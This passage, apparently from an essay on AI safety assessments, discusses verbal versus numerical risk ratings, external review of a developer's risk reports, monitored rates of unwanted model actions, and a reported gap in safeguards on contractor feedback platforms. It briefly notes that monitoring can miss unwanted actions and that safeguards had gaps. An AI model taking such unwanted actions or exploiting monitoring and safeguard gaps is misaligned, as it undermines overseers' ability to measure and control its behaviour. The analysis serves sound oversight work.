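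None of these statements gives a failure probability with the assumptions behind it. For risks that nobody can bound, a verbal rating is more honest than an invented δ. But readers cannot easily tell what evidence would prove "very low" wrong, so they depend more on outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about models automating research and found that this part did not adequately support its "very low" rating. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low" in August, after several cybersecurity incidents.

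Observed frequencies are closer to what a safety test provides. Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To turn this figure into a bound on future behaviour, a reader would also need the sample size, the share of such actions that the monitoring misses, and a reason to expect future use to resemble the monitored use.

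Developers could state numerical claims for narrow uses, with conditions like those in the refund example, and keep verbal ratings for the rest. Listing the conditions would help reviewers look for missing ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later found a gap in its safeguards on those platforms and raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said that finding it made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.
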